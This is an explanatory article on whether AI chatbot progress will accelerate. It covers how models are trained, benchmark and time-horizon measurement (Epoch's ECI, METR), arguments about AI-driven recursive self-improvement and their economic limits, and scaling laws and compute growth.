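# Will AI chatbots keep improving faster? The arguments, the evidence, and what gains in mathematics and personalisation show

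## How chatbots are improved and how the improvement is measured

An AI chatbot is a product that lets people converse with a large AI model in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Its rivals include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Early versions answered questions and drafted text. Later ones also write and run programs, search the web, read images and work through long assignments with little supervision. Researchers call the most capable general models at any given time frontier models, whether or not they have been released. One of the main disputes about AI is whether these models will keep improving at their present pace, speed up or slow down.

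The dispute over whether AI progress is accelerating is partly about facts and partly about wording. People who say it is accelerating often mean only that it is fast, and a chart that seems to settle the question may owe its shape to the test used. So it helps to know how developers improve models and what the usual charts measure.

### Four ways to improve a model

The oldest of the four is pretraining. Developers take a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and feed it trillions of pieces of text and other data. At each step the network predicts the next piece, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next piece and adjusts the numbers to make that piece slightly more likely. The network learns things like grammar and geography because they help it predict. Larger networks with more data and more computing power ("compute") predict better,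 and the improvement is so regular that researchers describe it with scaling laws. ChatGPT was first built on a pretrained model that OpenAI had tuned with human ratings. People compared answers, and further training pushed the model towards the ones they preferred. GPT-4, released in March 2023, came largely from repeating this process with much more compute.

Human ratings are slow and give a rather vague signal. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards replaces the rater with a program. The model receives a problem whose answer a computer can verify, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a piece of code that has to pass certain tests. It writes out a chain of reasoning and an answer. If the answer passes the check, training makes that kind of reasoning more likely, and the process repeats over a great many problems. For some time this hardly worked on language models,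 because long chains of unreliable steps almost never led to a right answer, so there was almost nothing to reward. By September 2024 the models were good enough, and OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used "reasoning model". The method is much harder to apply where nobody can check quickly and mechanically whether an answer is good, as with a business plan or a choice of research topic.

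A finished model can also use more compute to answer each question (inference compute), either by reasoning at greater length or by making many attempts and keeping the most common answer. The benchmark tables of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, include an example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of February 2025, was tested on a practice version of the AIME, an American mathematics examination for strong high-school students. The same model got 22% of the problems right without extended reasoning, 47% with an allowance of 16,000 tokens (pieces of text) for reasoning, 53% with 32,000, and 58% with 64,000. However, the extra compute is needed again for every question, and here each doubling of the allowance beyond 16,000 added only five or six points. Developers had sampled several answers and taken a vote well before o1, but o1 made long reasoning a standard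 feature, since training had now made the extra length worthwhile.

The last way is to improve the software around the model without changing the model itself. This software, often called a scaffold, passes the model's requests to a search engine or a code interpreter and feeds the results back. It can also provide memory by storing notes about the user or the task and adding them to the model's input later. OpenAI gave ChatGPT web browsing and the ability to run code during 2023 and began testing memory in February 2024.

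A new release usually combines several of these, which makes test scores hard to interpret. On the practice examination, o1 scored 73%, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model until then, had scored 6%. Some of that gap comes from training and some from longer thinking, but we can't tell from the two scores how much each contributed.

### Why single tests wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and 1% on the practice examination. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 87% to 91% on that examination, depending on how long it reasoned, and 25% to 27% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems.

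A test's difficulty affects how fast chatbots appear to improve. GSM8K scores alone would suggest that progress stopped after 2023, while the examination would show almost none until the autumn of 2024, then a sudden jump. When a benchmark is far too hard, models can improve a great deal and still score near zero. Once the best models score close to the maximum, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Researchers call this benchmark saturation, and Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually reach it in one to three years.

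Epoch's remedy is to join many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Give each model one number, C, for its capability. Give each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Then suppose that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A model well above that level should score near 100%, which is called saturation, and one well below it should score near zero. A computer then searches for the capability and difficulty values that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

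Models that took more than one test make it possible to put the tests on a common scale. GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on the practice examination, so the examination must be much harder than GSM8K. Dozens of later models took both the examination and FrontierMath, and their scores show that FrontierMath is harder still. GPT-4 and GPT-5 can therefore be placed on the same scale, although hardly any single test measures both well.

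This scale has no natural zero or unit, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a model at 150 cannot be called "15% better" than one at 130. The same page compares two benchmarks with equal difficulty and different slopes. A model that climbs from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a gentle slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. A sudden leap on one test may therefore reflect the steepness of that test rather than unusually fast progress.

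The ECI gives each model a single score, which can hide differences between skills. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, and it appears in their data. Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark but lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. An average over dozens of tests can rise smoothly while particular skills improve in jumps or not at all.

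### Timing tasks with humans

An ECI point also has no everyday meaning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. A mid-length task, working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, took people 56 minutes. One of the long tasks, making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times as fast, takes eight hours.

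Professionals with about five years' experience completed most of these tasks in more than 800 timed attempts, and researchers estimated how long the others would take. AI models equipped with tools then tried each task about eight times, and METR recorded every attempt as a success or a failure. The range of task lengths matters because, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, no existing benchmark was both easy enough to measure GPT-2, a 2019 model, and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR therefore combined three benchmarks and used human completion time as a common scale.

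A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated rate, usually 50%. To find it METR fits a curve of the same family as Epoch's:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Take an invented model that makes equal numbers of attempts at tasks of five lengths:

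| Task length for a human | Observed success | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 90% | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 80% | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 256 minutes (just over 4 hours) | 20% | 23% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 10% | 8% |

Fitting means trying values of h and β until the curve makes the observed successes and failures as likely as possible. For these figures, the best values are h = 64 minutes and β = 0.86. This β is close to the average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), after adjusting for a different base of logarithm. The 50% time horizon is h, or 64 minutes.

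The 80% horizon on this curve is about 13 minutes. The odds of success are even at 64 minutes, and an 80% success rate means odds of four to one. Each halving of the task length multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so reaching four to one takes about 2.3 halvings, which reduces 64 minutes to about 13. The formula is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The invented model reached 80% on the 16-minute tasks, but the horizon is calculated from the whole curve, not from one row of the table.

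So the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon because the slope is gentle. If β were twice as large, the 80% horizon would be 29 minutes. Slopes are gentle because the time a task takes people only roughly predicts how hard it is for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Success rates reach 80% only among tasks short enough that few are impossible for the model.

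Kwa and colleagues found that, for models from 2019 to 2025, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Both grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 and 207 days. The choice of threshold therefore changes how impressive a model looks but has little effect on the measured pace of improvement.

### How far to trust a time horizon

Time-horizon estimates are less reliable than the charts suggest. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The note's author says they have no idea whether the true value is nearer three and a half hours or six and a half.

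Part of the problem is the logistic curve used to estimate time horizons. METR (2026), in an analysis of its own modelling choices, put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at just under 12 hours, and its 80% horizon works out at a little over one hour. The analyst then changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, a strictly better result than its real one, and fitted the curve again. The 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. The curve allows for very few failures on trivial tasks, so a few such failures flatten it, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. A few hard tasks can matter as much. Removing the publicly available tasks cut the same model's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it had done so well on a few long optimisation problems among them.

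These problems arise because the models have nearly outgrown the test suite, so the time horizon saturates too. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, but by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's new suite includes tasks that take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones.

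Even a precise time horizon would be easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and a model is usually several times faster on the tasks it can do. The human times come from contractors who resemble a new hire with no knowledge of the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repairs to METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The tasks are also tidy. METR rated them for "messiness" on a 16-point scale, and Second Thoughts reports that the average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Most of the tasks involve software, and horizons can be much shorter for other work. For operating a computer by looking at the screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter in 2025, though they were growing at a similar rate.

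The slope of the trend is more reliable than any single point on it. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon is overestimated by a similar factor, so the doubling time barely changes.

### Fast, exponential, accelerating

Suppose the horizon is one hour today and doubles every 7 months. It will be 2 hours after 7 months, 4 hours after 14, 8 hours after 21 and 16 hours after 28. This is exponential growth at a constant rate, because the horizon grows by the same factor in each 7-month period. The gain per period grows from 1 hour to 2, then 4, then 8, so the line on an ordinary chart bends upwards, which is why people often call it acceleration. The line is straight on a chart with a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height.

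In the sense that matters for the dispute, progress accelerates only if the doubling time shrinks. At a steady 7 months per doubling, the horizon would grow from 1 hour to 8 hours in 21 months. If the doublings took 7, 5 and 3.5 months, it would take 15.5 months. If they took 7, 10 and 14 months, it would take 31 months, and progress would be slowing throughout. But the last doubling would add four hours, more than the previous two combined, and users might well feel it as the biggest jump so far. "Fast" is a looser term than "accelerating" or "exponential", since a horizon that grew by an hour every week would be fast but not exponential.

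Ho and colleagues compared their ECI capability scores with METR's horizons and found that capability tracks the logarithm of the horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Linear growth in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, and accelerating growth in the index corresponds to a shrinking doubling time. This relationship was observed in 2025 data and may not last.

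Some sources do claim acceleration in this strict sense. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons grew about 3-fold a year before 2024 and have grown about 10-fold a year since, which shortens the doubling time from seven and a half months to a little over three and a half. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

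Claims that progress has sped up are harder to establish than a long-run trend, because they compare two slopes, each based on fewer models. They are also more sensitive to measurement errors. METR concedes that most of its longer tasks have only estimated human times, and if those estimates are biased in one direction, so is the apparent speed-up of 2025. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve, and finds that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. On METR's original figures, GPT-4 stood at about 5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 in early 2025, so the leading models crossed most of that easier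 range during the years when the doubling time seemed to shorten. Some of the speed-up may therefore come from how time horizons are measured.

A well-known forecasting model from AI Futures has a setting for how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes. According to METR, changing that setting alone can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

People's forecasts of the doubling time depend mostly on what they think drives it. Some expect progress to accelerate because AI systems already do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Others think progress follows the growth of inputs, mainly compute and the money to buy it, and will slow when those inputs can no longer grow as fast as they have. Still others think progress is fast only where a computer can check the answer, so the rapid gains in mathematics and code are a poor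 guide to progress in other areas.

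## The view that progress will accelerate because AI helps to build AI

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The present version of the argument requires only that AI speed up its own developers' work, so that the next model arrives sooner and speeds up their work even more.

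This is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term that causes a lot of confusion because people define it differently. In a note on the economics of the subject, METR (2026) reports that some people use it for any feedback in which models help to build models, others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, and Anthropic uses it to mean AI that develops its successor without human help. Some feedback has certainly begun, but people disagree about whether it is strong enough to make progress accelerate.

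### The case from inside the laboratories

The fullest statement of the case is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026. It argues that ideas as big as the Transformer, the design behind current frontier models, arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is work Claude is good at. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

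Favaro and Clark then suppose that people only choose research directions, a small share of the work, while Claude does the rest. This would let each researcher direct far more work than before. They think gains would compound and progress would accelerate even if Claude never learns to pick good research problems.

OpenAI is more cautious. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The November edition reported that agents succeeded nearly half the time on two-to-four-hour research tasks, but still described humans as central to the work.

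The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, applied the same reasoning in its fictional scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The scenario follows an invented company whose AI agents take over the coding and then the research, with each generation speeding up work on the next. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, argues from METR's November assessment of Anthropic that the real world is several months ahead of that scenario. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory, including AI agents, will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands.

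This argument does not require AI to do all the research. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected, among other things, that the company had overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up before full automation. Full automation would not guarantee explosive progress, because even a hundred thousand automated researchers could make slower and slower progress if the remaining discoveries were hard enough.

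### When each gain brings the next one sooner

In the feedback loop, a better model does more of the research, or does it faster, so researchers find improvements to training sooner. Those improvements go into a new model, which is better still at research. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and each new one usually takes more work than the last. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the outcome as depending on whether self-improvement speeds up progress more than diminishing returns slow it down.

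Suppose that some measure of AI progress doubles in 12 months, and that nobody adds people or chips. The pace after that depends on how long each doubling takes compared with the one before. The table gives the total time in months for three values of this ratio.

| Doublings | Total gain | Each takes 0.8 times as long | Each takes equally long | Each takes 1.1 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
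| 1 | 2-fold | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4-fold | 21.6 | 24 | 25.2 |
| 3 | 8-fold | 29.3 | 36 | 39.7 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 40.3 | 60 | 73.3 |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 53.6 | 120 | 191.2 |

With a ratio of 0.8, the tenth doubling takes about seven weeks, and an endless series of doublings would finish within 60 months. That isn't realistic, because something would run out first. With a ratio of 1.0, progress is exponential but never accelerates. With a ratio of 1.1, AI still improves a thousandfold in sixteen years and may be helping at every step, but progress slows throughout.

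The table's three cases differ little in the early rows. A fourfold gain takes about two years in each, and the differences are smaller than the error in most measures of AI progress. Two years of data therefore can't reliably show which case applies. A forecaster has to choose a ratio, and that choice largely determines the forecast, as it does in the AI Futures model.

Economists have a standard way of writing the contest down. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. Suppose that A improves at a speed proportional to A^E. Then

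time for one doubling ÷ time for the doubling before it = 2^(1 − E)

A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to E = 1.32, a ratio of 1.0 to E = 1, and a ratio of 1.1 to E = 0.86. Progress accelerates by itself only if E is greater than 1, meaning that a 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up the discovery of further improvements by more than 1%.

In most industries, progress does not accelerate in this way. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues that research effort has risen while research productivity has fallen across a range of industries, products and firms, so steady progress takes ever more research effort. AI might be an exception because better algorithms also produce better researchers, which adds to research effort. However, *From Grind to Grasp* also points out that improvements can arrive faster even while each one takes more work,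 as long as enough people work in parallel. Faster progress would therefore not prove that the cycle of AI helping to build AI sustains itself.

### An estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out which side of the line AI is on. They break the loop into three links and multiply them:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

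Each link is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research, for example, is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. If the product of these elasticities is above 1, AI progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

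They estimate the return to research by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, according to a 2024 estimate. Staff and experimental compute have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They use the ECI to estimate how algorithms affect capability. Across past models, a 2.7-fold increase in training compute is associated with a gain of about 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

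The remaining link, from ECI points to research effort, is the important one, and there is almost no evidence on it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate how strong it would have to be, and find that each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5).

They then roughly compare this with what has happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that they got about four times as much done with Claude as without it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

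At 9% per point, the product of the three links is about 0.56. A 1% improvement in algorithms would therefore lead to a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, then 0.18%, and eventually a total of about 2.3%. The loop more than doubles each improvement, but the further gains die away unless the company keeps adding people and chips, whereas at 15% per point they would never die away.

This is why Cunningham and colleagues judge that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. But the judgment is fragile. They also cite a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year when every stage of training is counted. With that figure in place of the tripling, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the same 9% would be enough. Other corrections would weaken the case for a self-sustaining loop. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and they consider it very likely too high. Research effort may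 also have grown much faster than threefold, because OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. If so, each unit of effort has produced less progress than they assume. In METR's note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

The loop is probably getting stronger. The 9% is an average over a period that began when coding agents barely helped, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. At 15% per point, productivity would double about every five points. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff roughly doubled their estimates of their own output within a few months of 2026, to about 12 times what it would be without AI. If those estimates were sound, the gain might well exceed the threshold. But Infobae's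 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and a faster individual doesn't mean an equally faster company. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it's hard to say exactly how much.

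The calibration leaves out a slower feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data. A company's progress could therefore accelerate even if its algorithms alone would not sustain the acceleration.

### The part of the work that AI leaves untouched

Staff at Anthropic report being 12 times as productive, while METR estimates that the company is progressing only about twice as fast as before. Both could be true because the slow parts of a process limit the speed of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

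Take a research project that needs 100 days, one step after another. AI makes 55 of those days' work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45 as they were. The 55 days shrink to less than 5, the total is about 50 days, and output has doubled. In general,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how much faster it makes that share. With s = 12, output doubles when p is about 55%. Doubling s to 24 would raise the overall speed-up only from 2 to 2.1. Even instant work on the 55 days would bring it to no more than 2.2.

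(The 55% is not a measurement of Anthropic's work. It follows from the two multiples, one of which comes from those doubtful polls.)

Favaro and Clark accept the point. Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code with Claude that human review has become a bottleneck. OpenAI likewise expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and limit future progress.

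Supporters reply that the share of the work that AI cannot speed up shrinks as models improve. Reducing that share matters far more than further speeding up the rest. If AI could speed up 82% of the work instead of 55%, still by a factor of 12, the overall gain would be fourfold. There are some signs at both companies that the share is shrinking. Anthropic already has an automated reviewer for proposed code changes, and an analysis of past incidents on its chatbot's website suggests that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them.

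Research judgment is harder to automate and harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the human's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Mythos Preview, five months newer, won 64%. These rates flatter the models because the human had chosen badly at each of these moments. At 127 other moments, when the human's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The test shows that models' judgment is improving but is still well short of a good researcher's at its best.

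Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, the company's September model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with everything. These are a few people's recollections, but they are relevant because the objection depends on the assumption that this part of the work, coming up with new ideas, is fixed.

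### Experiments still wait for compute

Even if AI learned to do all the thinking, a large experiment would still occupy thousands of chips for days or weeks. Suppose that 25 of the 100 days in the example are spent waiting for experiments to run, and that AI does the other 75 days' work 12 times faster. The project then takes just over 31 days, a speed-up of 3.2. However fast the other work becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 4, because the experiments still take 25 days.

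This is a serious limit, because AI research is mostly experimental. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. They also cite evidence that some of the best algorithmic improvements improve results only in larger training runs. If so, even a brilliant automated researcher would have to wait for more chips before its discoveries were much use. Favaro and Clark themselves say that the availability of compute will largely determine the pace of progress once AI can build its own successors.

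Supporters can answer that better researchers waste fewer experiments and that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Probably the biggest open question about the loop is how far thinking can replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues say that one attempt to measure this from laboratories' past spending was inconclusive. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, in compute or anything else, but said it was not confident of this.

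AI may also run out of improvements to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest. Some tasks also have limited room for improvement. If code already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, further optimisation can at most double its speed.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR then gave six AI models the optimised code and up to $10,000 each for compute, and the models made it only slightly faster. People needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement. Mythos Preview's 52-fold gain on Anthropic's test came from code with far more room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world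 training speed-up. Most of the code and methods that matter to a leading laboratory are probably more like the speedrun code, because good engineers have already gone over them many times.

### What the view predicts for 2027

Favaro and Clark say that in 2027 AI systems could manage tasks that take a person weeks. This would be remarkable, but it wouldn't show that progress was accelerating. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 96 hours in February 2027 and 384 hours in October, which is more than nine working weeks.

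The acceleration view predicts that the doubling time will keep shrinking and that the ECI will rise by more points in 2027 than in 2026, without faster growth in compute to explain it. It also predicts a similar speed-up at any laboratory that relies on AI agents as heavily as Anthropic does. So far OpenAI's figures give this only weak support. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that, on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, but the difference could come from the different periods or versions of the index.

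The clearest evidence against the view would be a year in which AI took over much more of the research at several laboratories while their models improved no faster than before. That would mean the remaining human work, the wait for compute or the growing difficulty of the problems was cancelling out the extra help. A slowdown after deliberate pauses, like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026, would be much weaker evidence. A burst of faster progress that faded within a year or so would not fully fit either side's view, because AI would have sped up its own development for a while and then run out of easy improvements.

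## The view that progress follows inputs and will slow when they do

Models could also be improving simply because companies spend far more on them every year. On this view, the pace depends on how fast compute, data and money can grow, and AI's help with research is one input among several. Some expect fast progress for years because they think the inputs will keep growing. Others expect a slowdown soon because the inputs can't keep multiplying every year for long. Both groups start from a pattern that OpenAI researchers measured in 2020.

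### What ten times the compute buys

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its error, which researchers call the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a 50% probability would have a loss of 0.69.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that, with enough data and a well-chosen model size, the loss followed a simple formula:

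loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase takes 11% off what is left, so a hundredfold increase cuts the loss by about 21%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

A developer who wants the loss to fall by 11% every year must therefore use ten times as much compute each year as the year before. Adding a fixed amount of compute each year brings smaller and smaller gains. Going from one unit to two cuts the loss by 3.4%, while going from nine to ten cuts it by only 0.5%.

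The 2020 formula can't hold forever, since it has the loss falling towards zero and no model could predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues said themselves that the curve must flatten eventually. Later versions, such as the one in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), add a floor:

loss = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Only the part of the loss above the floor L∞ shrinks as compute grows. The exponent α also differs between settings, so 0.05 is a historical measurement rather than a universal constant.

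A small drop in loss can come with a large change in what a model can do. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reported losses on the company's internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability assigned to the correct next piece of code rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

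The size of that gain depends on the floor, which nobody knows. If the floor is zero, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 16% of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.5, the same drop removed 37%. OpenAI expects the loss to fall more slowly near the floor, but it also expects each small improvement there to bring a larger gain in ability. It also points out that letting a model reason at length makes it far more capable without lowering the loss. The scaling law is therefore a good guide to prediction error but a much rougher guide to what users get.

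### The arithmetic of steady progress

Developers can also get more out of the compute they have. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute to train a larger model. By their figures, developers with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. People call this the Chinchilla law, after the model they trained. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to it let developers reach the same loss with 43% less compute for a model the size of GPT-2, and 75% less for one the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

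*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the two laws disagreed partly because Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a much larger share of a small model than of a big one. Kaplan's law, which was fitted to small models, led the industry to train its big ones inefficiently for about two years.

Researchers multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". Common estimates are that training compute grows about fivefold a year and efficiency about threefold, so effective compute grows about fifteenfold. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, this steady growth produces the same gain every year. The table shows how the yearly gain changes if either growth rate falls.

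| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Effective compute | Yearly gain, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 100% |
| 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | 74% |
| 2.5× | 2× | 5× | 59% |
| none | 3× | 3× | 41% |

If compute growth halved to 2.5 times a year, the yearly gain would fall by about a quarter, since ln 7.5 is 26% smaller than ln 15. An index rising by 14 points a year would instead rise by a little over 10. A time horizon doubling every four months would instead double about every five and a half. Most users probably wouldn't notice this slowdown for a year or so.

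The third row may be more realistic than the second, because developers also need compute to find better algorithms and, as with the Chinchilla law, to get the most out of them. But if efficiency grows tenfold a year, as a more recent estimate suggests, halving compute growth reduces the yearly gain by only 18%. How much slowdown people expect from scarcer compute therefore depends a lot on how they measure algorithmic progress.

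Supporters of fast progress use the same regularity. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei, who runs Anthropic and was one of Kaplan's co-authors, cites scaling laws to argue that capabilities grow exponentially with more compute. This is imprecise, because if the ECI rises with the logarithm of compute, and the time horizon doubles each time the ECI rises by a fixed number of points, then the horizon grows as a power of compute. It grows exponentially over time only as long as compute does.

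### Where the inputs could run short

Money is the input that pays for most of the others. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlini (2025) puts the cost of the most expensive training run at a few tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and a few tens of millions five years later, about a thousandfold increase, or fourfold a year. At that rate, a run would cost tens of billions of dollars after five more years and tens of trillions after ten, about the size of the American economy. Spending on training could therefore grow at this rate for a few more years, but not for another decade.

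Carlini compares AI with the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget was 0.1% in 1958, grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four. Anyone extending that trend in the mid-1960s might have expected a base on the moon. Within five years the share had halved, and it never recovered.

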